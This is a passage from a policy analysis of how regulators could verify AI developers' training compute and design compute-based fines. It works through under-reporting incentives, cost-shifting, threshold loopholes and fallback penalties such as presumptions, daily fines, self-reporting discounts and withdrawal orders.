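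It is not yet a routine tool. Large training runs don't produce exactly the same result each time, so the checker has to decide how much difference to accept. Baker and colleagues list tests for misleading code and data among the problems researchers still had to solve in 2025. The checker also needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" between rival countries, but a developer and its own government might agree on one more easily.

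### Employees and inspectors

Employees can tell a regulator what the chips were used for, which the regulator often can't learn from hardware records. An engineer might know that a run labelled as an experiment became part of the released model, or that the developer left a stage of training out of its report. Few employees would know the total number of chip-hours, so a tip would usually help the regulator decide where to look rather than how large the fine should be.

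Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company. Both groups consider these methods well established. The EU's whistleblower protections already cover breaches of the AI Act, including false reports about compute.

### What is ready, and what it would expose

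Baker and colleagues also describe devices that could check computing as it happens. Security features inside a chip could record traces of its work, and network taps could intercept the data that chips send one another. Many of these devices had not been built or thoroughly tested by July 2025. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that one version, a secure processor attached to existing chips, would take less than two years to design and test.

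The table summarises what each method can establish and what confidential information it involves.

| Evidence | Confirms a declared run | Rules out undeclared runs | Status | Confidential information involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Upper limit only | For that provider's chips | Available | Customers' spending and chip use |
| Chip inventories | Upper limit only | If they are complete | Available with site access | Location and size of data centres |
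| Electricity use | Roughly | Weakly | Available for totals, research for types of work | When and how hard chips are working |
| Training logs | Yes, if accurate | No | Available | Model design and amount of data |
| Partial recomputation | Yes, for sampled steps | Only as part of compute accounting | Research in 2025 | Model, data and code |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Available | Whatever employees reveal |
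| Chip features and network taps | Potentially | Potentially, on monitored chips | Research in 2025 | Potentially all work on the chip |

The methods that reveal the most about a model also expose the developer's most valuable secrets. The theft of a model could cost a developer far more than a $20 million fine, so developers have a legitimate reason to resist handing over copies. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains during an investigation. Researchers hope to reduce the risk further with technology that lets a checker confirm a fact about a model without seeing the model.

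Deliberate concealment would make all of these checks less reliable. But Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, designed their proposals for governments that don't trust each other. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country has some advantages, because it can demand documents, question employees under oath and visit data centres if the law allows it. Scher and Thiergart note that this kind of access can often replace technology that isn't ready yet.

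## How can reporting choices and cost-shifting shrink the base of the fine?

A developer can shrink the base of its fine in three ways. It can report a false figure, such as $140 million for a training run that cost $200 million. It can move or relabel some of the cost and then report truthfully, for example by buying chip time at a discount from one of its own investors. Or it can build models that need less training compute but more computing each time someone uses them. Only the first is fraud, and only if the developer knew the figure was false. The other two are usually legal, and developers often have business reasons for them unrelated to fines.

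### What a hidden dollar saves

Economists usually analyse under-reporting with a model of income tax evasion. Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income Tax Evasion*, assume that a taxpayer decides how much income to declare by weighing the tax saved against the risk of an audit and a penalty. The same calculation works for compute. Let *s* be the penalty rate, *q* the chance that the developer will have to pay a fine for a safety violation, *a* the chance that an audit finds the hidden compute, and *k* the penalty for each hidden dollar. Hiding a dollar lowers the expected fine by *s* × *q* and adds an expected penalty of *a* × *k*, so it loses money if:

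*k* > *s* × *q* / *a*

Suppose the penalty rate is 10% and the developer thinks it has a 5% chance of ever paying a fine. Hiding a dollar of compute then saves half a cent on average. If an audit has a 10% chance of finding the hidden dollar, hiding it is unprofitable when the penalty for hiding exceeds 5 cents per dollar. Once the state has found a violation and the developer expects the maximum fine, each hidden dollar saves 10 cents, so the penalty for hiding has to exceed $1. Both thresholds are about a tenth lower if the audit also corrects the base, because a developer that is caught then loses the saving too.

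A developer's incentive to understate its compute cost therefore depends on when it has to commit to a figure. New York's first RAISE Act draft required a figure every year, so most developers would have chosen theirs when they had very little to gain from lying. California's SB 1047 required no filing of compute cost, so a developer would first have argued for a figure in court, when each dollar it excluded could cut the fine by up to ten cents.

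New York's penalty for a false filing would have worked better against small lies than large ones. At its 5% rate and the same 5% chance of a fine, hiding a dollar reduces the expected fine by a quarter of a cent, so with a 10% audit chance, the penalty must exceed 2.5 cents per hidden dollar to deter the lie. A developer that reported $700 million instead of $1 billion could have owed 5% of the reported amount, or $35 million, which is about 12 cents per hidden dollar. If it had reported $110 million, the maximum would have been $5.5 million, or 0.6 cents per hidden dollar. The 15% rate for later violations would have raised that to 1.9 cents, still below the 2.5 cents needed.

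Large lies are easier to find, though, because cloud bills and electricity use give a rough check on the total. Suppose the chance of discovery equals the share of compute that the developer hides, so that hiding 30% carries a 30% risk. If the developer hides a share *h* of its compute cost *C*, its expected gain is:

(*s* × *q* × *h* − *k* × *h*²) × *C*

The gain is largest when *h* = *s* × *q* / (2*k*). With a penalty of 5 cents per hidden dollar, the developer in the first example would hide 5% of its compute before any violation and all of it after one. A regulator would struggle to tell a 5% understatement from an honest estimate, but an understatement that small would have little effect on the fine.

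Yitzhaki (1974), in a comment on Allingham and Sandmo's paper, pointed out that tax penalties often depend on the tax evaded rather than the income hidden. A higher tax rate then raises both the saving from evasion and the penalty. This matters for compute because the rates that would deter a serious violation are far above 10%. At the 200% rate in the earlier example of skipped safety tests, hiding a dollar saves ten cents before any violation and $2 afterwards, so a fixed penalty of 5 cents per hidden dollar would not deter hiding. A penalty for hiding set as a multiple of the fine's rate would rise with the saving. With the chances used earlier, it would have to be more than half that rate before a violation and more than ten times that rate afterwards. The penalty can't be a multiple of the fine actually avoided, because a developer that has broken no safety rule has avoided no fine.

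### Staying below the threshold

A developer just above a coverage threshold can gain much more from each dollar of compute spending it hides, because a small understatement frees it from every duty in the law. Suppose complying costs $5 million a year and the law covers developers that have spent more than $100 million on compute. The table shows what a developer saves in one year by reporting $100 million.

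| True compute cost | Amount hidden | Saved per hidden dollar | Penalty needed per hidden dollar at a 10% audit chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 million | $5 million | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| $200 million | $100 million | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| $1 billion | $900 million | 0.6 cents | 5.6 cents |

For the developer at $105 million, a hidden dollar is worth 200 times as much as the half-cent reduction in its expected fine, but the two incentives are about equally weak for the largest developers.

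A developer could also stay below some thresholds without lying. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that SB 1047 appears to have counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26 operations. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, called the next 9 × 10^25 fine-tuning, and stayed outside the law with a total of 1.8 × 10^26.

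Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning whenever it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They estimate that about 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from chance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an earlier model.

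Both state bills also required a model to exceed two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. For example, training with 8-bit numbers could reduce the cost of the cheapest 10^26-operation runs to about $80 million. Casper and colleagues recommend covering models that exceed either threshold. They point out that a developer can trade one measure against the other, since human-written data are expensive but take no compute to produce, while model-generated data are cheap but take a lot of compute.

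### One training run at six prices

Cost-shifting affects the price of a chip-hour more than the number of chip-hours. The table shows a hypothetical training run of 100 million chip-hours under a law that bases fines on what the developer actually paid. For chips the developer owns, the hourly cost is the purchase price of $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server and network, spread over every hour of the chip's life. It excludes electricity.

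| How the developer got the chip time | Price per chip-hour | Compute cost | Maximum fine at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rental | $3.00 | $300 million | $30 million |
| Multi-year rental | $2.00 | $200 million | $20 million |
| Multi-year rental with a 40% discount from an investor | $1.20 | $120 million | $12 million |
| Own chips, written off over four years | $1.14 | $114 million | $11.4 million |
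| Own chips, written off over six years | $0.76 | $76 million | $7.6 million |
| Spare capacity that it had to pay for anyway | No extra cost | $0 | $0 |

Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Two identical training runs could therefore have very different costs, depending on which contract the developer assigned them to.

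Companies also have some freedom in estimating how long their chips will last. Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six in 2023. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Both changes altered the yearly cost in the accounts without affecting how much computing the servers could do.

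Spare capacity is a problem because large developers often commit to paying for a minimum amount of compute. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through April 2036, which Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage". If a developer with such a contract trained a model on chips that would otherwise have been idle, it could argue that the run cost nothing extra, but an accountant could equally well assign the run its full share of the contract's cost.

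### When the supplier is also an investor

Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell compute to Anthropic and own shares in it, and some of their investment depends on the compute. According to Zinner, Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans, which it can recover by paying Anthropic less under other contracts. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these three companies' cloud marketplaces (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026, *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*).

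Because the supplier and the developer make so many payments to each other, the supplier could charge less for compute and make up the difference elsewhere. In the table's example, the 40% discount is worth $80 million. The supplier could recover it by taking more shares or a larger commission on marketplace sales, and neither would appear as a compute cost.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Anthropic's suppliers undercharge it, but outsiders cannot check. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the company does not disclose how much it pays each of the three suppliers and had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from them. Anthropic did file a chip lease and several financing agreements, but with large parts blacked out, including the prices of chip pods, or groups of linked chips (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

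Suppliers' accounts would not provide the missing information. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts had filed with the US securities regulator that year. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Alphabet referred to its customer as "a private company".

The prospectus's related-party sections do not help either, because they cover holders of voting shares, and Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the owners of the nonvoting shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

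A regulator could demand the contracts, but it would still have to decide what any shares or loans were worth. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued the Anthropic notes it held at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expects some difference, since a lender and a borrower measure the debt from different positions. But the $15.7 billion gap is many times the cost of any training run so far, so a regulator could not easily identify an $80 million discount in such a deal.

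Developers may not pay all their chip rent in cash. Broadcom, a chip company that leases equipment to Anthropic, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, according to Rijo. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying. If a law counted only cash paid during training, a run on these chips might appear to cost nothing. Counting the interest would make the same run cost more the longer Anthropic took to repay the notes.

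It seems unlikely that anyone would design such deals to reduce a compute-based fine. An $80 million discount would lower the maximum fine by $8 million, and with a 5% chance of a fine, the developer would save an average of $400,000, which matters far less than the financing. But if the law used the price actually paid, a developer that happened to get a discount from an investor would still face a lower fine.

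### Lessons from transfer pricing

Multinational companies move costs and profits on a large scale when they can save enough tax. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023) estimate in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that companies shifted 36% of multinational profits to tax havens in 2015. That figure includes profits shifted through transfer prices and through other methods, such as loans between affiliates.

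*Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (Davies, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examines transfer prices directly, comparing what French exporters charged their affiliates with what they charged independent customers. It found no evidence of tax avoidance once tax havens were left out. Most of the lost tax came from 450 firms exporting to ten havens, so companies seem to distort their prices mainly where the saving is large.

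A compute-based fine of 10% gives developers little reason to hide compute spending. Moving a dollar of profit from a country with a 21% tax rate to one with a 6% rate saves 15 cents, which is 30 times the half cent in expected fines saved by hiding a dollar of compute. The two incentives can also conflict. A developer that buys chip time from an affiliate in a low-tax country saves tax by overpaying, but this would raise its penalty base. At a penalty rate of 200%, however, lowering the price would save 10 cents per dollar in expected fines, much closer to the 15 cents saved in tax by shifting profit.

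Even at a 10% rate, the incentive rises to ten cents after the state finds a violation, but by then the developer has signed its contracts and used the chips, so it would have to falsify records to change an old price. The developer could still argue about labels, for example by claiming that a block of chip-hours went to an experiment or to a different model. These disputes are probably a bigger risk than elaborate corporate structures, because a developer doesn't have to plan them in advance.

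### Joint projects and open releases

If one company spent $150 million on the first stage of training a model and another spent $150 million on the rest, each might report only its own half. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. New York's first draft similarly defined a "person" to include a group "acting in concert". A regulator would still have to prove that the companies were cooperating, which would be harder if they had no written agreement.

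A single company could also lower its reported cost by publishing a half-finished model. Casper and colleagues would generally leave out the cost of free, openly available resources, so a developer could spend $180 million on a base model, release it, and then count only the $20 million spent finishing it. They suggest closing this loophole by counting the cost of anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

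A developer could wait seven months, but its competitors would have the base model in the meantime. Excluding $180 million from the base of the fine would save the developer $900,000 on average, too little to justify giving away a model and falling half a year behind. Avoiding a threshold might be worth more, but probably still not enough to justify the delay and the giveaway for a leading developer.

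### Models that need less training

Developers have a much stronger reason to reduce training compute than to hide it. Spending a dollar less on compute saves the dollar plus half a cent in expected fines. The fine therefore has almost no effect on how they build models, and the public gains when a model costs less to train. But lower spending also reduces the maximum fine, even if the model is just as capable and a violation just as dangerous.

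Pistillo and Villalobos describe several methods that could shrink the base of the fine. In one set of experiments, the best models trained by distillation matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one can save 20% to 76% of the compute. Two related techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation, use an existing model to speed up the training of a new one, which may end up better than the original.

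Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that thresholds allow for savings of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model. Applying the same adjustment to a fine would risk inflating its base. If distillation reduced the cost of a model from $500 million to $200 million, a regulator that multiplied the actual cost by ten would use a base of $2 billion, four times what the model would have cost without distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that the estimated savings come from experiments not designed to measure them.

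Developers can also let a model use more compute each time it answers a question, for example by working through a problem at length or trying several solutions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute, within certain limits. Even larger trades are possible in mathematics and coding.

Such a trade could reduce a $500 million training cost to $5 million and the maximum fine from $50 million to $500,000. If each answer originally cost a tenth of a cent, it would now cost between ten cents and $1. That extra cost would use up the $495 million saved on training after between 500 million and 5 billion answers. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, so its developer would do better to spend more on training. A company that needed only a few million answers for its own research would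 still save money by making the trade.

The base could include the computing a model uses to answer questions, but the fine would then rise with the model's popularity, much like a fine based on revenue. The base would also keep growing after release, so legislators would need to specify which period counts.

### Valuing compute at market prices

SB 1047 and New York's first draft valued compute at average cloud prices at the start of training. This rule removes most of the differences in the table of six prices, because the base would not change with spare capacity, a discount from an investor, a longer assumed life for the chips, or rent paid with notes. New York's draft also specified US prices, so training in a country with cheaper computing would not have lowered the base.

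Neither bill defined the market average, though. Short-term and multi-year rental rates are both market prices, and in the table they produce maximum fines of $30 million and $20 million for the same run. The average could also depend on whether the developer weighted prices by spending or averaged the advertised ones. Companies that design chips only for their own use would have no rental price, so they would have to choose a comparable chip.

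The rule can also base a fine on money the developer never spent. If a developer rented chips at $1.20 an hour when the market price was $2.00, its fine would be two thirds higher than one based on its actual cost. That is reasonable if the fine is meant to reflect the scale of the training, since two developers that used the same number of chip-hours would face the same maximum fine. It is harder to defend if the fine is meant to reflect what the developer could afford.

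Using market prices also doesn't stop a developer from leaving chip-hours out of the base. A developer that labelled 30 million of its 100 million chip-hours as experiments would shrink its base by 30%, whatever the price per chip-hour.

### New York's clause on affiliates

As first introduced in the New York State Assembly, the RAISE Act required courts to disregard corporate formalities and make affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had designed their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and, as a result, the state could not recover penalties or damages or get a court order.

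Both conditions would have been hard to prove. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax, financing and other ordinary reasons, so the attorney general would have needed evidence that the developer meant to avoid liability. And if the developer that broke the law could pay its own fine, the structure would not have prevented the state from collecting it.

More importantly, the clause determined who had to pay the fine, not how large it was. Suppose one company in a group had trained frontier models costing $300 million, and its affiliate had trained others costing $700 million. The first company's maximum fine for a first violation would have been 5% of $300 million, or $15 million. Joint liability could have made the affiliate help pay that $15 million, but it would not have raised the maximum to the $50 million that a single company with the same models would have faced. The attorney general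 might have used the "acting in concert" definition to treat the group as one developer, but the bill did not say when that definition applied to affiliates.

The draft also let a developer transfer its legal duties to another company by giving that company full intellectual property rights to a model and keeping none. A corporate group could have undone New York's decision to base fines on a combined total by putting each model in a separate company. Investors such as Amazon and Google would probably have remained outside the clause, because the bill did not define "affiliated" and their agreements with Anthropic limit their stakes to 12% and 14.99% unless they waive the limits.

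### The FRONTIER Act's spending definition

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts AI development spending regardless of how a company accounts for it. The bill uses this total only for thresholds, but a compute-based fine could use a similar definition. This definition prevents a developer from lowering the total by spreading costs over more years. Suppose a developer buys $6 billion of chips and writes them off evenly over six years. After three years, its accounts would show only $3 billion of expense, but the bill would count the full $6 billion when the developer incurs it.

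But the bill's total covers only the previous 36 months. Four years after the purchase, the chips would add nothing to it, even though the developer might still be training models on them and recording $1 billion a year in depreciation. A developer that bought its chips early could therefore appear smaller than one that rented the same capacity.

The definition covers amounts "paid or incurred", so it would include rent that a developer owed but had covered with notes. A discount from an investor would still reduce the total, because the developer neither paid nor owed the difference.

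The bill adds affiliates' spending to the developer's own, which makes it harder for a company to escape the thresholds by splitting itself up. However, it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which on a strict reading could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The definition would also leave out a supplier with a minority stake and no control.

The hardest question is which spending is "attributable" to development. The definition does not mention serving customers. Anthropic recorded $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the third quarter, these costs were 58% of its revenue, or about $9.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026). Anthropic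 would probably exceed the bill's $10 billion threshold however it divided the nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, because the bill also counts earlier spending and costs other than compute. But moving 10% of that total from training to serving customers would reduce the base of the fine by about $1.9 billion, and a 10% fine by about $190 million.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

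## Which penalty designs still work when compute is uncertain?

A compute-based fine can still work when the compute figure is missing or doubtful if the law gives courts another way to calculate the amount. Legislators can add a second basis for the fine, let the regulator estimate compute, or charge by the day. They can also use sanctions that don't require calculating an amount, such as ordering a developer to withdraw a model. Each of these designs works badly for some developers, so a law would probably need to combine several.

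### The highest of three amounts

The EU's AI Act sets its maximum fine at the higher of a percentage of revenue and a fixed sum. A law could add compute as a third option, capping the fine at the highest of 10% of the model's compute cost, 3% of worldwide revenue, or $15 million.

At those rates, the compute cost affects the maximum fine only if it exceeds $150 million and the developer's turnover is less than about 3.3 times the compute cost. Suppose a developer spent $500 million on compute. If it has no revenue, the maximum is $50 million, and reporting only $300 million would lower it to $30 million. With a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million whatever the compute cost, so hiding compute would not reduce it. Compute cost, the least certain base for the fine, therefore matters mainly for developers with low revenue. Many of these are young companies that rent their chips,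 and their cloud bills are among the better records available.

Taking the highest amount also means that errors tend to raise the maximum. If the same developer had a turnover of $1.5 billion, the correct maximum would be the $50 million based on compute, slightly above the $45 million based on turnover. Overestimating compute by 40% would raise the maximum to $70 million, while underestimating it by 40% would lower the maximum only to $45 million. Legislators would also have to define two bases instead of one, and companies could challenge either definition in court, as Meta has done with Ofcom's definition of revenue.

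### Estimating the base when records are missing

US anti-dumping law has a well-tested way of dealing with companies that withhold their figures. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than their normal value, which is usually the price in the exporter's home market. The Commerce Department calculates extra duties on these goods largely from the exporters' own records, so an exporter with unfavourable figures has a reason to withhold them.

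Under the U.S. Code's *Determinations on basis of facts available*, if an exporter withholds information, misses a deadline, obstructs the case or supplies figures that the Commerce Department can't verify, the department fills the gap with other available facts. If the exporter also failed to cooperate to the best of its ability, the department may choose facts unfavourable to the exporter, including the highest duty rate from any stage of the same case. Since 2015, the department has not had to estimate what the duty would have been if the exporter had cooperated. It still has to check second-hand information against independent sources where it can.

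According to a passage reproduced by the U.S. Court of International Trade, the second step is meant to keep a company from doing better by refusing to cooperate than by cooperating fully. New York's first RAISE Act draft had no such fallback for a missing compute report.

A compute law could use the same two steps. If a developer had lost some of its logs in a system failure, the regulator would make its best estimate of the training compute. If the developer refused to hand over its logs, the regulator could presume that every chip-hour available to the developer during the training period was used to train the model, unless the developer proved otherwise.

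Suppose a regulator learns from sales records and a site visit that a developer had 200,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 432 million chip-hours, worth $864 million at $2 an hour, so a maximum fine of 10% of that value would be $86.4 million. If the training run really used 250 million chip-hours, the developer could lower the maximum to $50 million by handing over its logs.

The presumption fails if the true figure is higher than the presumed one. If the developer had also rented chips abroad without the regulator's knowledge, and the run had cost $1.1 billion, keeping quiet would lower its maximum fine by $23.6 million. A regulator should therefore choose a figure near the top of the plausible range and treat continued silence as a sign that the figure may still be too low.

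Presumed figures also lead to a lot of litigation. OpenJurist's *Determinations on basis of facts available* counts 2,066 court decisions that apply the anti-dumping provision, the latest in March 2026. A developer could also argue that a fine is a punishment, whereas an anti-dumping duty is a charge on imports. Courts might demand stronger evidence before letting a state calculate a punishment from an unfavourable guess.

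### Penalising the false figure separately

A presumption discourages a developer from withholding records, but the developer could supply false ones instead. The law therefore also needs a customs-style penalty for false figures, calculated from the true compute cost or the amount hidden.

Suppose the state has already found a safety violation and the developer expects the maximum fine. Its true compute cost is $500 million, so if it reports honestly, it will be fined $50 million. If it reports $300 million and the lie goes undetected, it pays $30 million. If an audit finds the lie, the developer pays the full $50 million plus a penalty for the $200 million it hid. With a 10% chance of discovery, that penalty has to exceed $180 million to make lying unprofitable. With a 50% chance, it has to exceed only $20 million.

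A penalty of $180 million for a false report would be hard to defend against the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, but a penalty slightly above $20 million might be upheld. So a state should audit the compute figure thoroughly whenever it seeks a compute-based fine. These audits would seldom be needed, and each could focus on one developer and one model.

The law also has to allow for honest error. The European Commission asks for compute estimates that are accurate within 30%, but a penalty that applied only to larger errors would give every developer a reason to underreport by 30%, which would reduce the maximum fine in the example by $15 million at no risk. A better rule would protect developers that followed an agreed counting method and kept records to show it, much as US tax law protects companies that document their transfer prices.

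This design can't help when nobody can establish how much training compute a developer used. It is also weak when the law's definition of training compute is vague, because a developer can then defend a low number as a reasonable reading of the law.

### Charging by the day

Besides the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would use daily fines, which can be calculated without knowing how much compute was used. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

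Daily fines suit duties that the developer can meet at any time, such as handing over compute records. If a developer could avoid a $50 million fine by withholding its records, daily fines of $250,000 would exceed that amount after 200 days, and daily fines of $1 million would exceed it after 50. Regulators often depend on companies to answer requests for information. According to Mills, the European Commission first used its new AI Act powers in early September 2026, when it wrote to over 30 AI companies asking for information.

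A daily fine can grow too large while a company pursues a reasonable legal challenge. At $1 million a day, a developer that disputed a request in court for two years and lost would owe up to $730 million. A court could suspend the fine during the case and restore it if the challenge proved baseless. Legislators would also have to define a single violation, since a state might otherwise charge separately for each missing document.

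A flat daily penalty also doesn't vary with the developer's size, and it can discourage self-reporting. A developer that discovers a year-old violation already owes up to $365 million, so it has a strong incentive not to report the violation if it thinks nobody else will find out.

### A lower fine for developers that come forward

A discount for self-reporting can solve that problem. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the usual economic model of fines and finds two advantages. The state doesn't have to spend money detecting violators who report themselves, and those violators pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

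The discount leaves deterrence intact if the fine for reporting equals the expected fine for staying silent. With *p* as the detection probability, *F* as the full fine and *r* as the fine after a voluntary report, the condition is:

*r* = *p* × *F*

In practice, *r* would be slightly lower so that violators prefer to report. In the earlier example of skipped safety tests, the break-even fine was $1 billion and the detection probability was 30%, so a developer that reported itself should pay about $300 million. That equals its gain from skipping the tests, so it would still have no reason to skip them. If the law cut the fine by 90%, the developer could skip the tests, report itself the next day, pay $100 million and keep $200 million of its gain.

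The European Commission gives full immunity to the first cartel member to confess, which breaks this condition. But immunity makes cartels less stable, because each member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer that acts alone has no partner who might confess, so there is less reason to offer it immunity.

The right discount is hard to set because the regulator doesn't know *p*, the chance that a silent violator is caught, and developers may estimate it differently. A developer that puts the chance at 50% expects to pay $500 million if it stays silent, so it would report for $300 million, and the discount weakens deterrence for it. One that puts the chance at 10% expects to pay only $100 million, so it won't report. The regulator can limit the loss of deterrence by offering the discount only before an investigation starts. It also has to keep looking for silent violators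 as hard as before, since the right discount depends on their chance of being caught.

If the fine is a percentage of compute cost, the discount doesn't remove the uncertainty about that cost. But the law could offer the discount only to developers that hand over complete compute records, which would give the regulator reliable data when it needs them.

### Recovering what the developer saved

Under US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy, a civil penalty should at least recover the financial benefit a polluter gained by breaking the rules (Federal Register, 2005). The EPA then usually adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation, so that the polluter ends up worse off than companies that complied.

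Since 1984, the EPA has used a computer model called BEN to estimate how much a company gained financially from a violation. The model compares what the company would have paid, and when, if it had complied on time with what it actually paid. It covers delayed costs, which the company paid late, and avoided costs, which it never paid.

Suppose a law required an AI developer to install $20 million of security equipment at the start of 2025 and to spend $6 million at the end of each year on testing. The developer did neither until the start of 2027, when it bought the equipment and paid its penalty. If it could earn 10% a year on its money, the benefit would be:

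delayed cost = $20 million × (1.10² − 1) = $4.2 million

avoided cost = $6 million × 1.10 + $6 million = $12.6 million

The developer gained two years' return on $20 million and avoided spending $12 million on testing, the first half of which also earned a year's return. Its total benefit is $16.8 million. BEN calculates this kind of benefit by converting both sequences to their value on the day the violation began, taking the difference ($13.9 million here) and adding returns up to the day of payment. It also adjusts for inflation and tax. If the developer could immediately deduct every cost at a 21% tax rate, the benefit would fall to $13.3 million.

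According to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, BEN needs the dates of the violation, compliance and payment, the cost of compliance and the year of that estimate, none of which is training compute. The result is also fairly stable when the return changes. A return of 5% instead of 10% would give about $14.4 million, and 15% would give about $19.4 million. That range is much narrower than the range of most estimates of a model's compute cost.

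At a 30% chance of detection, the total penalty in this example would have to exceed $56 million, so the amount added for seriousness would have to be more than twice the gain.

The more serious problem for AI is that BEN assumes a company would have earned the same revenue if it had complied. The EPA calls extra revenue from a violation an "illegal competitive advantage". It asked for comments on whether a model could estimate this revenue, and commenters broadly agreed that none could, so the EPA now examines such gains case by case. Revenue from releasing an AI system early is a gain of this kind. If a developer saved $5 million by skipping tests and gained $300 million from reaching the market first, a BEN calculation would recover less than 2% of the total gain. Recovering gains therefore works much better for neglected security, staffing and audits than for decisions made to beat a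 competitor.

The EPA also rejected a proposal to charge polluters either their gain or the harm they caused, whichever was lower. It argued that this would reward violations whose gain exceeded the measurable harm, and that pricing environmental damage is extremely difficult. Pricing the harm from a skipped AI test would be even harder if nothing had gone wrong yet.

### Orders to stop

A regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model without knowing what the model cost, and the withdrawal can cancel the developer's gain without anyone measuring it. If a developer released a model 60 days early and earned an extra $5 million a day, a 60-day suspension that cost it the same amount each day would cancel the $300 million gain. If the chance of detection were 30%, the suspension would have to last 200 days to deter the early release.

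Several proposals in Congress include such orders. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as combining civil penalties with emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency powers would apply almost immediately, long before most of the draft's other measures. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that another bipartisan bill, sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

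These powers are meant for emergencies, so they may not apply to a developer that files late or skips a test without causing visible harm. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 set an especially high trigger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. A high trigger protects developers from hasty orders but leaves most violations to be punished by fines.

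Regulators could also act through a developer's customers. McKernon and colleagues treat fines as a secondary tool and would require companies to check that any advanced model they use is on a government register. An unregistered model would then lose its business customers without a court having to calculate anything.

The strongest objection to withdrawal is that it also punishes customers. A hospital or bank that had built its systems on the model would have to replace it at short notice. A regulator might therefore hesitate to act against the most widely used models, and their developers would know this. A withdrawal order also can't recall a model whose files the developer has already published, and it may have little effect on a model the developer uses only internally. *Certified Safe* lists such unsanctioned deployment first among the challenges for a system that requires approval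 before release.

Some orders would still require a regulator to measure compute, even if no fine depended on it. For example, the SAFE AI Act draft would let a federal AI centre make developers set and follow limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is one of the main inputs.

### Bonds, insurance and signatures

A law could require a developer to post a bond before training a large model. The developer would deposit, say, $50 million or pay a guarantor to promise that amount, and would forfeit the bond if it broke the rules. The state would hold the money before any dispute began, and could keep it until the developer supplied its compute records. Withholding the records would then cost the developer money every day without a separate fine.

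Depositing a $50 million bond would cost a developer $5 million a year if it could otherwise earn 10% on the money. That is small next to a $500 million training run but could keep out a small company with a safe product. A fixed bond may also be too small to deter, since a developer with a 30% chance of being caught would expect to lose only $15 million. Setting the bond as a share of planned compute instead would give developers a reason to understate their plans.

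Compulsory insurance can help when compute is uncertain because it gives the developer its own reason to be honest. The insurer can inspect the developer and may refuse to pay if the developer lied on its application. But a refused claim could leave injured people without compensation, so the law might have to make the insurer pay them first and recover the money from the developer. Insurers also have few past AI disasters to base prices on, and would probably limit how much they covered.

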